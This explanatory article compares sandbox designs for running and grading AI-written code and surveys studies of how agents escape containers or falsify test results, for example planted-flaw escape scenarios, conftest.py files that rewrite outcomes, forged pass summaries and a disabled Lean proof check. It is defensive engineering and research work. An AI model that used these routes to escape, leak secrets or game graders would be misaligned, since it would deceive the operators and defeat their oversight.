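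Closing the network would not have protected the password, because a program can reveal a secret through its running time alone. Gast and colleagues recovered an access token this way, one character per test run, in about 16 minutes on average. Hiding exact running times makes this harder, but the reliable measure is to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

The study covers a small group of systems, including one that an author had set up, and the researchers did not carry out complete attacks because the systems were in use. Several of the staff responsible for six of the systems rated access to other students' solutions as a low risk, because assignments changed each semester and staff checked for plagiarism. They worried more about the host, which held grades and personal data. A patch checker's operator might similarly tolerate a candidate that reads public tests, but not one that reads a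 key.

### Testing the sandbox from inside

GitLab's hidden variable is hard to find by reading a configuration, but a program inside the container can list its environment variables. The SandboxEval tests, which Rabin and colleagues wrote by hand in Python, also inspect the sandbox from inside. Each attempt is recorded as successful, failed or unclear. The researchers had also asked three small Code Llama models to write such tests, but most of that code wasn't fit to run.

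Rabin and colleagues assumed that the sandbox might be badly misconfigured. They ran the harmless tests directly, such as reading the processor type or listing a directory. For changes to files, they checked only whether the code had permission to make them. For the most dangerous actions, they used substitutes. For example, if a test could write random bytes to a directory, they took this as a sign that code might fill the disk.

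Dyff, the framework they tested, already had strict settings. It ran untrusted code as an ordinary user in a separate container, blocked almost all network traffic, limited time and resources, and placed gVisor, an extra protective layer, between the container and the host's kernel. The attempts had these results:

| Attempt | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|
| Reading details of the platform, processor, memory, disk and network | Succeeded |
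| Reading environment variables | Succeeded, including keys and IP addresses |
| Listing other users and their processes | Failed |
| Writing to files | Succeeded only under `/tmp` and `/proc` |
| Contacting outside servers, by eight methods | Failed |
| Gaining root access, corrupting files, shutting the system down | Failed |

A successful attempt doesn't always mean the sandbox is faulty. Ordinary programs need to know the time zone and the amount of memory, and Linux provides information about running processes through `/proc`. Access to the keys was a fault, however, and it prompted a review of which variables the container needed. On a research laptop without a sandbox, every attempt to communicate with the outside succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

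Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes only indicate risk and that 51 tests can't cover every attack. For instance, a failed attempt to become root is little evidence that the sandbox would stop an attacker who knows a kernel flaw. The tests are better at finding configuration mistakes, which were the main problem in the university systems. An operator can run a similar script with the image and options used for real candidates, and rerun it whenever either changes.

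### Separate environments for grading

In *Sandman*, a paper from Amazon, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of sandboxed grading at scale. They describe a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of coding agents. Each sandbox is a container on a shared cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. For three of the four groups of runs, they estimate that the sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4 percent as much as the graphics processors that trained the models.

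The agent works in one sandbox, and the trainer grades its patch in another. When the agent stops, the trainer compares the repository with its original version and extracts the changes as a patch, leaving out files that configure the tests. It then starts a second sandbox from the same image, restores the official tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Background processes, altered packages and other leftovers therefore stay in the first sandbox. The score is zero if the tests fail or the patch doesn't apply, but if the infrastructure fails, the trainer tries again.

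Cleaning a used sandbox would be quicker than starting a new one, but `git reset` followed by `git clean` restores only the repository's files. These commands don't affect installed packages outside the repository, the home directory, environment variables, the time zone or running processes. Yan and colleagues tested this with 787 gradings per method, using real patches and leftovers they had planted. The plain reset led to 64 wrong outcomes, including all 60 cases that followed deliberate contamination.

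Their alternative, which they call checked reuse, records the state of all these things when the sandbox starts. After each grading it restores them, or deletes the sandbox if it can't. It produced no wrong outcomes in the test, but it checks only what it has recorded and can't repair a sandbox that was defective from the start. One such sandbox was reused three times, after which four patches wrongly scored zero. Reuse didn't save machine time either. When Yan and colleagues replayed eight recorded workloads, creating a new sandbox for each grading reserved the fewest hours, because reusable sandboxes are idle some of the time. Sandman creates fresh sandboxes by default, and most checkers have even less reason to reuse them.

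Removing old sandboxes reliably was also difficult. If a caller stopped waiting while Kubernetes was still creating a sandbox, the sandbox could start later with nothing responsible for it. In one stress test, at least 4,181 more sandboxes were running than the agents could use. If a caller stops waiting, Sandman now finishes creating the sandbox anyway, then deletes it or keeps it for a later request.

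Killing a command at its deadline can also leave child processes running. Sandman kills the command's process group, a set of related processes, but a child that has started its own session is no longer in that group. In one of eight test scenarios, such a child survived, and only the later state check found it. Deleting the whole container, as in the Docker example, avoids the problem.

An endless stream of output caused another failure. An early version of Sandman's command program stored all the output, reached its 2 GiB limit and crashed in less than 10 seconds. The later version kept a limited amount and discarded the rest, more than 5 GB in all, until the normal timeout ended the command at 20 seconds. It is better to keep reading after the storage limit is reached, because otherwise the connection fills up and a legitimate test suite that prints a lot hangs until the deadline and fails.

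### How the conditions change the verdict

Restrictions can also make correct code fail. Yan and colleagues measured this with the reference patches, meaning the developers' own fixes, for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They varied eight conditions, each with two settings:

- a limit on processor time, or none
- one processor core, or all of them
- a tight or a generous memory limit
- outgoing network traffic open or closed
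- root or an ordinary user
- a small or a large area of memory for sharing data between processes
- a fixed or an unset hash seed, which can affect the order in which Python goes through some collections
- the image's time zone or another one

Testing every combination of the eight conditions would have taken 2⁸ = 256 runs per patch. The experiment used 16 combinations, chosen so that the effect of each condition could still be separated from interactions between pairs of conditions. Each patch was graded twice under each combination.

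The verdict was stable for 481 of the 500 patches. It depended on the conditions for 15, or 3 percent. The deciding condition was the closed network for 11 of these and the restriction on processors for the other 4. Of the remaining patches, 2 failed consistently because of their images and 2 gave erratic results.

So closing the network would probably make a correct patch fail on about one task in 45. This is acceptable in most checkers, because the error rejects good code rather than admitting bad code, and an open network would let every candidate send data out or attack other machines. In training, though, a model would get no reward for solving any of the 11 tasks, however often it succeeded.

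The operator can find tasks that need the network beforehand by running the tests on the reference patch with the network closed. If they fail, the operator can keep the network closed and add the missing packages or data to the image, or replace an outside server with a small local one inside the sandbox, since the loopback interface still works. If neither is possible, the operator can leave out the affected tests or drop the task. Opening the network for a preparation step is safe only if no candidate code runs during that step, including the installation scripts of any packages the candidate adds.

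The rate may be higher than 11 in 500 for other projects. These tasks come with prepared images that already contain their packages, whereas an ordinary project might download something every time its tests run. Yan and colleagues also examined 2,401 tasks in another collection, SWE-Gym, and found that 4.8 percent depended on the conditions in some way. Some of those needed more than 8 GiB of memory.

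The same experiment also ran the tests as an ordinary user instead of root. None of the 15 changes seen with the reference patches came from this restriction, but it did affect some agents' patches that installed substitute packages.

### Checking the declared conditions

A setting in a configuration file doesn't prove that a restriction is in force. In one live check, Yan and colleagues started six sandboxes labeled as having outgoing traffic blocked, and all six could reach the Internet. The label didn't block anything, and the version of Sandman that started them didn't install the network rules. The 2,540 sandboxes already in the cluster with the same label did have the rules, so the label couldn't be used to tell which sandboxes were restricted.

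Sandman now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. A small probe inside each grading sandbox compares the actual conditions with the declared ones, checking outgoing network access, processor cores, processor quota, memory limit, user, time limit, hash seed and time zone. Among 7,514 stored readings, the probe found 116 in which the declared and actual memory differed (8 GiB against 16 GiB). When Yan and colleagues deliberately declared a wrong time limit and hash seed on 240 sandboxes, the probe rejected all 240. It can't verify a condition that nobody declared or that it can't read.

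Omitting a setting can do as much harm as setting it wrongly. At one point the grader sent no time limit, so Sandman's command program used its default of 300 seconds and cut off longer test suites. With the intended limit of 1,800 seconds, the reference patches passed again.

### Reference patches and empty patches

These faults all cause patches that should pass to fail. So before training, Sandman's operators grade two known patches for each task under the same conditions as the actual run. The reference patch must pass twice, and an empty patch must fail twice. For `median`, the repaired function must pass and the old one must fail.

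Testing the reference patch exposes missing packages, blocked connections that the tests need, and limits that are too tight. Testing the empty patch exposes checks that accept everything, including a test command that finds no tests. In SWE-bench Verified, two Django tasks accepted the empty patch, so the operators removed them. An earlier group of training runs had included both tasks, and stricter tests showed that about a fifth of the passes on them were wrong. These wrong passes made up less than 0.4 percent of all verdicts in those runs.

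The test takes between 0.06 and 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, which is little time for a task that will be used to judge hundreds of candidates. But it needs a known correct patch, which a new bug doesn't have. The operator can still run the empty patch and check that the older tests pass on the unmodified repository.

Testing a checker on two known patches shows little about how it grades the many possible patches between them. The two-list check for `median` passes this test but still accepts code that returns the mean. Grading a stored patch also skips the step where the checker extracts the changes from the agent's sandbox, and that step can fail on its own. In a short validation run of 640 gradings, 165 patches applied only after the grader had undone edits that were already in the task's image. An operator can include the extraction step by putting the reference patch into an agent's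 sandbox and letting the checker extract it.

It is also unclear whether this extra care produces better models. Yan and colleagues compared six pairs of training runs, with and without a package of changes that included the two-patch test, a limited pool of reused grading sandboxes and access tokens. The models trained with the package solved 2.3 percentage points fewer of the held-out tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.2 points. A second test on the same pairs fell just short of statistical significance. The package changed the tasks, the grading and the waiting times all at once, and half of the gradings waited for a new sandbox. The result therefore doesn't show that checking the tests did harm, but it also doesn't support the idea that such checks improve learning.

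### Sandman's isolation choices

Sandman restricts the network tightly and the rest of the container fairly loosely. Its current rules for coding tasks block all outgoing traffic except replies and connections within the sandbox. They also block the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a program can often obtain credentials. Installing rules for both incoming and outgoing traffic raised the median sandbox creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

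An earlier version blocked outgoing traffic but not incoming traffic, so an unrelated container on the cluster could send commands to a sandbox and could have changed the files of a grading run. Each sandbox now requires its own token for commands and accepts connections only from the trainer and the machine it runs on. `--network none` blocks traffic in both directions, but Sandman's agents need to send commands over the network.

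Model-written code runs as root inside the container, with no seccomp filter, user namespace or read-only file system, though Linux offers all three. Docker would have applied a seccomp filter by default, but the cluster's Kubernetes settings did not. The sandboxes also share the host's kernel with other users' containers. Yan and colleagues explain that virtual machines would have required different hardware or nested virtualization, and that gVisor only partly supports the network rules they use.

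They therefore say explicitly that they don't claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine. Their security checks covered only their own containers, on one cluster, and the training studies used Python tasks. This may be a reasonable compromise for code from the company's own models, on machines that the same team runs, but it would be a poor choice for a public service that accepts patches from strangers.

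## How strong the sandbox needs to be

Sandman runs model-written code in ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let a candidate out, even if the operator has set up the mounts and the network carefully. Some operators consider a hardened container enough protection, with restrictions like those in the `median` example. Others put a second kernel between the candidate and the host. Google's gVisor provides that kernel as an ordinary program, while Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

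### The three positions

The case for containers depends on the kind of harm an operator expects. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's comparison of the main designs, says Docker with a system call filter is probably fine for code the operator wrote and reviewed, because the danger is accidental interference. Coding tools on developers' laptops, such as Cursor and Codex, rely on similar restrictions because they mainly guard against a helpful agent that is sometimes careless. A checker that only has to handle faulty patches faces much the same risk.

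For some work, even containers may add too much overhead. *Sandlock* (2026) addresses Python calls that last about 50 milliseconds, which are too short to justify preparing an image and namespaces. Its sandbox restricts the code with Linux features that don't require root access, and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

gVisor's developers object that code in a container still talks to the host's kernel, so it is "only one system call away from host compromise". A filter helps most when it permits only the calls that a particular program needs. An operator who wants one filter for every program has to leave most of the kernel open. This is a serious objection for a checker of repositories, which can't know in advance what the next project's tests will do.

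Supporters of microVMs want to keep the code from reaching the host's kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) argues that the code uses a stripped-down kernel inside the virtual machine, and to reach the host it would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker microVMs because it considers them the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Firecracker also lets the host choose which communication channels the code gets. AWS uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' code, and the commercial agent sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use microVMs.

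### How a system call travels

Suppose the `median` tests read their lists from a file. Opening the file requires a system call, which each design handles differently.

When the candidate opens a file in a container, its system call goes to the host's kernel. If the seccomp filter permits the call, the kernel opens the file with the same code it uses for every other program on the machine. Docker's default filter allows about 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them could give the candidate control of the host. A mistake in runc, the program that sets up Docker's containers, could do the same.

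gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can act on it and hands it to the Sentry, a program that reimplements Linux's system calls in the language Go. The Sentry can answer many calls alone. If the candidate asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. For a file on the host, a helper process called the Gofer provides access. The Sentry does make some calls to the host's kernel, but the candidate can't choose them or set their arguments directly. To get out, a candidate would normally need a flaw in the Sentry and then a second flaw in the host's kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can reach.

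In a microVM, a real Linux kernel inside the virtual machine opens the file. If the contents aren't yet in memory, this guest kernel requests a block of data from its virtual disk, and the monitor reads the block from a file on the host. A candidate that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it would have to exploit a flaw in the monitor's imitation of disks and network cards, in the host kernel's support for virtual machines, or in the processor.

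gVisor's *Security Model* disputes that virtualization hardware by itself makes a system safer, since the code that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. But gVisor's own introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation" and objects mainly to their cost. Neither design reliably stops side-channel attacks, in which code infers another program's data from the behaviour of the shared processor.

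### Published flaws and slow updates

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one server with their default settings. It also counted the flaws published over the two years to May 2026 in each product's engine, the component that isolates the code.

| Engine (product) | System calls the engine may make | Host details exposed, out of 28 | Published flaws | Flaws that could cross to the host |
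|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc, containers (Daytona) | No filter | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | 84 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker, microVMs (E2B) | 55 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor, microVMs (Arrakis) | Filtered, number unknown | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun, microVMs (microsandbox) | No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is not a fair test of a hardened container, because Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode. That mode switches off the system call filter and several other protections, and the operator can't restore them without changing Daytona's code.

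The counts also leave out flaws in the Linux kernel, and exposure to these is the largest difference between containers and the other designs. About 3,500 became public in the same two years. A program might use any flaw that it can trigger without special privileges to escape a container that has no filter, while in a microVM the same flaw usually affects only the guest kernel.

The difference between three flaws in gVisor and two in Firecracker is weak evidence about which is safer. Both Firecracker flaws appeared in 2026 and could affect the host, but neither came with a demonstration of a complete takeover. gVisor is tested continuously by automated tools, and anyone can inspect the results. Firecracker has no comparable public testing, though Amazon may well do it internally. libkrun has no flaws in this count, but that is more likely because few people have looked for them than because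 the code is sound.

The age of the installed version can matter more than the choice of engine. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released a fix for each of these flaws on the day they announced it, and gVisor's developers had usually released theirs months earlier. But Arrakis had not updated Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days and lacked fixes for two serious flaws. The self-hosted version of E2B had not updated Firecracker for 399 days and lacked a fix that had been available for about six weeks. Daytona's default installation, by contrast, had an up-to-date runc. An operator who installs a microVM product and doesn't update it could be running candidate code in a sandbox with a publicly known flaw.

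### Speed and compatibility

Evidence on start-up times is poor. Sandlock's 10 milliseconds is a design goal. According to shayon.dev, microVMs boot in milliseconds, and a service can save a running machine with its packages installed and restore copies of it, but the article gives no measurements. For most checkers, a difference of a few milliseconds hardly matters, because other set-up work, such as installing Sandman's network rules, takes far longer.

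gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent more time for reading files in sequence. This made no practical difference to agents that waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from a model. A test suite that reads thousands of small files has no such wait to hide the delay, so its deadline may need to be longer.

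Compatibility is a bigger concern for acceptance checks, because a system call that gVisor handles incorrectly can make a correct patch fail. *Sandlock* raises this objection for build tools in particular. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, provide the best evidence on it. They ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections of programming tasks under both runc and gVisor, with these pass rates:

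| Collection | Cases | runc | gVisor before repairs | gVisor after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

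The repairs added about 1,300 passes. Many of the failures came from a few projects, so one repair could fix hundreds of cases. One project needed a file-copying system call that gVisor had not implemented. gVisor's handling of another call made the terminal program tmux use almost a whole processor core while idle. Tencent contributed more than ten repairs to gVisor, so other operators can use them.

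Some tests that seemed to fail only under gVisor were unreliable. A test for the website generator Jekyll failed about a third of the time in any environment, depending on the order in which the tests ran. An Android build often failed under gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs when Tan and colleagues repeated it under runc. gVisor's slower system calls had made an existing timing error more likely to cause a failure.

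The two systems may have disagreed on individual cases despite their nearly equal totals, because cases that pass only under gVisor can cancel out cases that pass only under runc. The published totals don't show how many there were of each. The account may also favor gVisor, since it appeared on gVisor's website and Tencent had already chosen gVisor. Still, the test was large and used real projects, so incompatibility is a weak reason to reject gVisor for most code. Grading the reference patches under gVisor would reveal the remaining problem cases.

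Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor to microVMs mainly because of cost. gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs have to run directly on physical servers. Some cloud providers actually do allow microVMs to run inside virtual machines, but this can be slower and isn't available everywhere. MicroVMs should have fewer compatibility problems than gVisor because they run a real Linux kernel. However, Firecracker can't give code direct access to a GPU, so tests that need one require a different virtual machine monitor, such as Cloud Hypervisor.

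### Can models get out of containers?

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether frontier models could escape a container (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). They built 18 scenarios and planted a known weakness in each container. Some weaknesses were configuration mistakes, and others were published flaws in the container software or the kernel. To escape, the model had to read a file outside the container. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm.

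Security experts rated the difficulty of the scenarios from 1 (easiest) to 5. Each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. In the March 2026 results, the leading models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2, which were largely configuration mistakes. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. No model succeeded at levels 4 and 5, which included the harder kernel scenarios. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

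Those limits didn't last long. Marchand and colleagues soon added results for newer models, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier budget. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, succeeded at least once in every scenario. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's own attempts to break out. Some of the improvement came from the larger budget, but an operator should still assume that a leading model with enough time can exploit a known flaw in an unpatched container.

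Every scenario in the study had a weakness with a known solution. In the first results, the models found no new flaws, as Help Net Security's *Breaking out* noted. The study therefore doesn't show that models can escape from a well-configured, fully patched container. The researchers also excluded escapes from virtual machines, so the results don't show how much safer gVisor or a microVM would be.

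A patch under test is also less able to escape than the models in the study. Those models had a shell, a network connection and, in most scenarios, root access, and they could try one approach after another. A candidate for `median` runs for at most 30 seconds without a network and can't call the model, so any escape has to be written into the patch beforehand. However, the agent may have worked for hours in a similar sandbox before submitting the patch, so that sandbox needs to be at least as strong as the one in which the checker runs the tests.

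Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. An operator can run many containers in one virtual machine that holds nothing else, rather than starting a new one for every run. Code that escaped its container would then reach other candidates and their results, but not the rest of the company's systems.

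### Access that the operator has allowed

Stronger isolation doesn't help if the candidate can do harm through access that the operator has allowed. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents got out through a package service that their sandbox was allowed to use. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product. The flaw, not yet repaired at the time, could let an agent send data out through an approved server. Vercel Sandbox runs its code in microVMs, but the flaw concerned the traffic they were allowed to send.

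During the escape study, models also found four routes the researchers had not intended. Two used default login details for the surrounding virtual machine.

The best protection is to allow fewer connections, or none, as in the `median` example. Even in a perfectly isolated sandbox, a candidate could still falsify its test result.

### Files that leave the sandbox

A file written inside the sandbox can also do harm after the run, if a program on the host later treats it as instructions. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, examined four widely used coding agents (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity) and found several cases of this. In most cases the agent only wrote to files in the project folder, as it was allowed to do. A program outside the sandbox, such as an editor extension or a version-control tool, then read those files and ran code that the agent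 had chosen. The CodeRabbit flaw followed the same pattern.

The developers of the affected tools have fixed most of these faults. Google rated the two in Antigravity difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in stressing the danger. But they reproduced the faults, and a stronger sandbox doesn't by itself remove the problem, since a microVM that shares a project folder with the host has it too.

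Cohen and colleagues recommend treating project files as sensitive if they can start programs, asking for approval when an agent changes them, and running any tool that reads them under the same restrictions as the agent. A checker can avoid most of the risk by taking only the result out of the sandbox. If the candidate passes, the checker should forward the patch it received before the run, not a copy of the folder where the tests ran. The patch may still contain a file that a developer's editor will run, so the checker should reject changes to such files unless the task requires them.

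### Choosing a sandbox

Let c be the extra cost of a stronger sandbox for one run, L the loss from an escape, and p and q the chances that a candidate escapes from the weaker and the stronger sandbox. The stronger one is worth its price if

(p − q) × L > c.

Suppose the stronger sandbox costs an extra tenth of a cent per run. If an escape would cost $100,000, the stronger sandbox pays for itself if it prevents one escape per 100 million runs. If an escape would only mean rebuilding an empty test machine for $100, it has to prevent one per 100,000 runs. Nobody knows p or q, but an operator can often estimate L, and several facts about the checker affect one side of the inequality or the other.

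Other customers on the same machine make L large, and an operator who accepts code from strangers must expect some of them to attack. A public service should therefore use gVisor or a microVM, with a separate sandbox for each run. Secrets on the same machine also raise L, but moving them to another machine is usually easier than strengthening the candidate's sandbox.

The model's capability affects p. A small model that makes ordinary mistakes is unlikely to write a working kernel exploit. For a leading model, particularly one being trained with rewards for passing, the escape study is good reason to add a second kernel or at least a surrounding virtual machine.

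Patching speed affects both p and q. An operator who can't update the host's kernel promptly has a stronger reason to keep candidates away from it, but also has to keep gVisor or the monitor updated. How hard it is to add a second kernel depends largely on the machines the operator already has. On ordinary rented machines, gVisor is usually the easiest to add. On physical servers, microVMs avoid most of gVisor's compatibility problems.

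### What would settle the dispute

No one has run the same capable models against all three designs with each design fully patched, properly configured and given the same access. Such a test should use equal budgets and report the number of escapes, the cost per run and the share of correct patches rejected.

Counting escapes alone would not be enough to show that a sandbox is strong enough, because escapes should be rare. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. For example, if five attempts at each of 18 scenarios all failed, the rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate of one escape in 100 million attempts would take about 300 million failed attempts.

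A more practical test would use recent, real flaws. Researchers could install each sandbox as it was just before its developers repaired a flaw, then see whether a model trained before the flaw was announced can find and use it. They could also record how many days each year a typical installation remains open to a published escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov have begun measuring this for products, but operators need the figure for the whole installation, including the host's kernel.

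## Whether to trust a test result from the sandbox

Even if no candidate ever escapes from the sandbox, the result that comes out of it can be false. Suppose the checker runs the tests for `median` with pytest and finds "2 passed" in the output. That line comes at the end of a sequence:

1. pytest starts a process and imports the test file. The test file imports `stats.py`, which contains the candidate.
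2. The tests call `median` on the two lists and compare the answers with 2 and 2.5.
3. pytest stores the outcome of each test in memory.
4. pytest prints a summary and exits with status 0 if every test passed.

All of this happens in one process, which contains the candidate's code from the first step. That code can read the expected values, interfere with the comparison, change the stored outcomes, or print its own summary and end the run early. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a stronger sandbox would not help, because such attacks use only access that the test run grants. They cite BenchJack, an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

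The table orders the common designs from weakest to strongest. Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its place in the table and SWE-bench's are based on Houlamy and colleagues' account of the two programs. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, appears three times because each task's author chooses the design.

| Where the tests run | Systems | What the candidate can still influence |
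|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own environment | Inspect (typically), Harbor by default | Every tool and file that the tests use, and the report |
| In a fresh environment | SWE-bench, Harbor with a separate verifier | The test runner's process and its report |
| In a fresh environment, with the candidate under its own user account | Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The values it returns, and later tests in the same container |
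| In a fresh environment, with the judge outside | SplitBench | The values it returns |

### Tests in the agent's own environment

Harbor's *Overview* describes the simplest arrangement. A task consists of an instruction, an environment and a test script. After the agent finishes, the script runs in the same environment and writes a number, the reward, to a file there. The tests run on everything as the agent left it, including any running server or newly installed package, so nobody has to decide which files to carry over.

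Anything the agent has tampered with is also still there. In one attack on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks that uses this arrangement, the agent replaced a download program. The test set-up later used that program to install the test runner, and the installed runner reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three frontier models to pass the tests for 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without solving the tasks, and did not show them the grading code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22 percent), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because the models were told to cheat, this measures how many tasks allow a false pass, not how often agents cheat without being told to.

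Inspect's scorers run in its own process on the host, but a scorer that has to run the agent's code usually does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, as Houlamy and colleagues note. If the scorer then accepts a test report from that sandbox, running on the host makes it little safer. A scorer that took only the value of `median([4,1,3,2])` from the sandbox and compared it with the expected value on the host would be much closer to the strongest design.

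Some evaluators run tests in the agent's environment and try to detect tampering. In *sudo L7*, a benchmark of 60 engineering tasks, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) run the repository's tests in the agent's container but never use the outcome as the score. A model grader reads the test output along with the agent's changes and the transcript, so a doctored test suite is at least visible to it. The benchmark also records signs of tampering and copies in the scoring criteria only after the agent has stopped. Using a model grader suits requests such as "make this faster", which no single test suite can judge. In a study of three other model graders, each agreed with a software engineer on 85 to 86 percent of the criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. However, the study measured ordinary grading and doesn't show how often a forged report would go undetected.

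### A fresh environment with the operator's files

A checker can leave most of the agent's changes behind by grading the patch in a fresh environment with the operator's tests, as Sandman does. Harbor (2026) announced a similar option in May, which lets a task list the files to copy from the agent's sandbox into a separate one for the tests. Running processes don't carry over, so the agent has to save everything the tests need in a file.

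This helps most when the agent's answer is only data, such as a number in `answer.json`, because none of its code runs beside the tests. If the answer is a new `stats.py`, the tests have to import it, which puts the agent's code back inside the test runner's process.

Restoring `test_stats.py` is not enough either, because a patch can add a `conftest.py` that changes the outcomes pytest reports, even though the tests are correct. Yan and colleagues report that an agent at Amazon bypassed the tests with such a file, which is why Sandman leaves these files out of the patch. DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, runs its tests in a separate environment but applies the agent's whole patch there, so any file the patch adds is present during the run. For `median`, the checker should copy only `stats.py`.

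The test report is still a weak point because a patch can print lines in the log that look like passes, a problem acknowledged in a comment in SWE-bench's grading program. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the program catches this only if the test command also exits with an error, and the patch may be able to control the exit status too.

The broadest estimate of what separation achieves comes from Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*. They collected 419 episodes of cheating from 178 task packages in three benchmarks, some spontaneous and some provoked. For each episode they asked whether a given protective measure, used alone, would have made it impossible. Grading in a separate environment would have closed the route in 82 to 95 percent of the affected packages in each of four categories:

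- the agent sees protected material
- the agent controls files that belong to the grader
- undeclared files reach the grading run
- the score comes from a source the agent controls

Running the agent as an ordinary user would have removed about half of the first two categories. Restricting system calls and blocking the network removed 2 percent each, and resource limits removed nothing. This is unsurprising because these measures protect the host.

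None of the measures helped when the grader turned a failure into a pass or the tests didn't capture the task. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in its own environment and gave the submission full marks. But the submitted source contained a setting that switched off part of Lean's proof checking, so the grader accepted an invalid proof.

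Zeng and colleagues tested separation with live attacks and got a much less reassuring result. For each task, they ran the reference solution, noted which files it changed, and copied those paths into a new sandbox that held the grading code. One model that could read the grading code then searched for false passes, and another repaired the grader after each success, for up to 15 rounds. They used GPT-5.6-Luna for both roles, a weaker model than those in the later tests. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 then obtained a false pass on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

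| What the attacker knew | Original grader | Separate environment | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| The task and publicly documented tricks | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| The task and the grading code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

Separation blocked most of the published tricks but hardly slowed an attacker who could read the grading code. This is compatible with the BenchShield estimate, which concerns attacks that had already happened, whereas Zeng and colleagues' attacker could look for new ones. Their initial separation was also permissive, usually copying the agent's whole working directory.

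One task shows why the repairs took so many rounds. The agent had to fix a calculation in Astropy, a library for astronomers. At first the agent's tests were transferred along with its code and replaced the real ones. The repairing model limited the transfer to one source file and added its own tests. The attacker then disabled the comparison function those tests used, which it could do because its code ran in the same process as the tests. It also defeated the replacement function, and later skipped tests or ended the run early. All three of Opus 5's attempts against the final grader failed.

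The repairs had to pass a review, a replay of known correct solutions and a fresh honest attempt. With these checks, Opus 5's success rate on honest work fell only from 93.1 to 91.2 percent. Without them it fell to 71.2 percent, because some repairs blocked correct solutions along with the attacks.

### A separate account for the submitted code

Harbor's Rewardkit Worker, proposed in October 2026, runs the candidate outside the test runner's process. The test program calls the Worker, which executes the candidate under an unprivileged user account and returns the output. For `median`, the comparison with 2.5 would then take place in a process that the candidate can't modify, and file permissions would keep the candidate from reading the expected values.

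This is a large improvement for little work, since the tests can stay in one container. Houlamy and colleagues list the remaining problems. The expected values are still in the container where the candidate runs, so a wrong permission or a kernel flaw could expose them. The Worker limits running time and output size, but relies on the container to limit memory, processor time and network access. All tests of a task share that container, so one can affect the next. Each task's author also has to decide when to use the Worker and what to believe, and a grader that treats the submitted program's exit status as proof of success is no safer than before.

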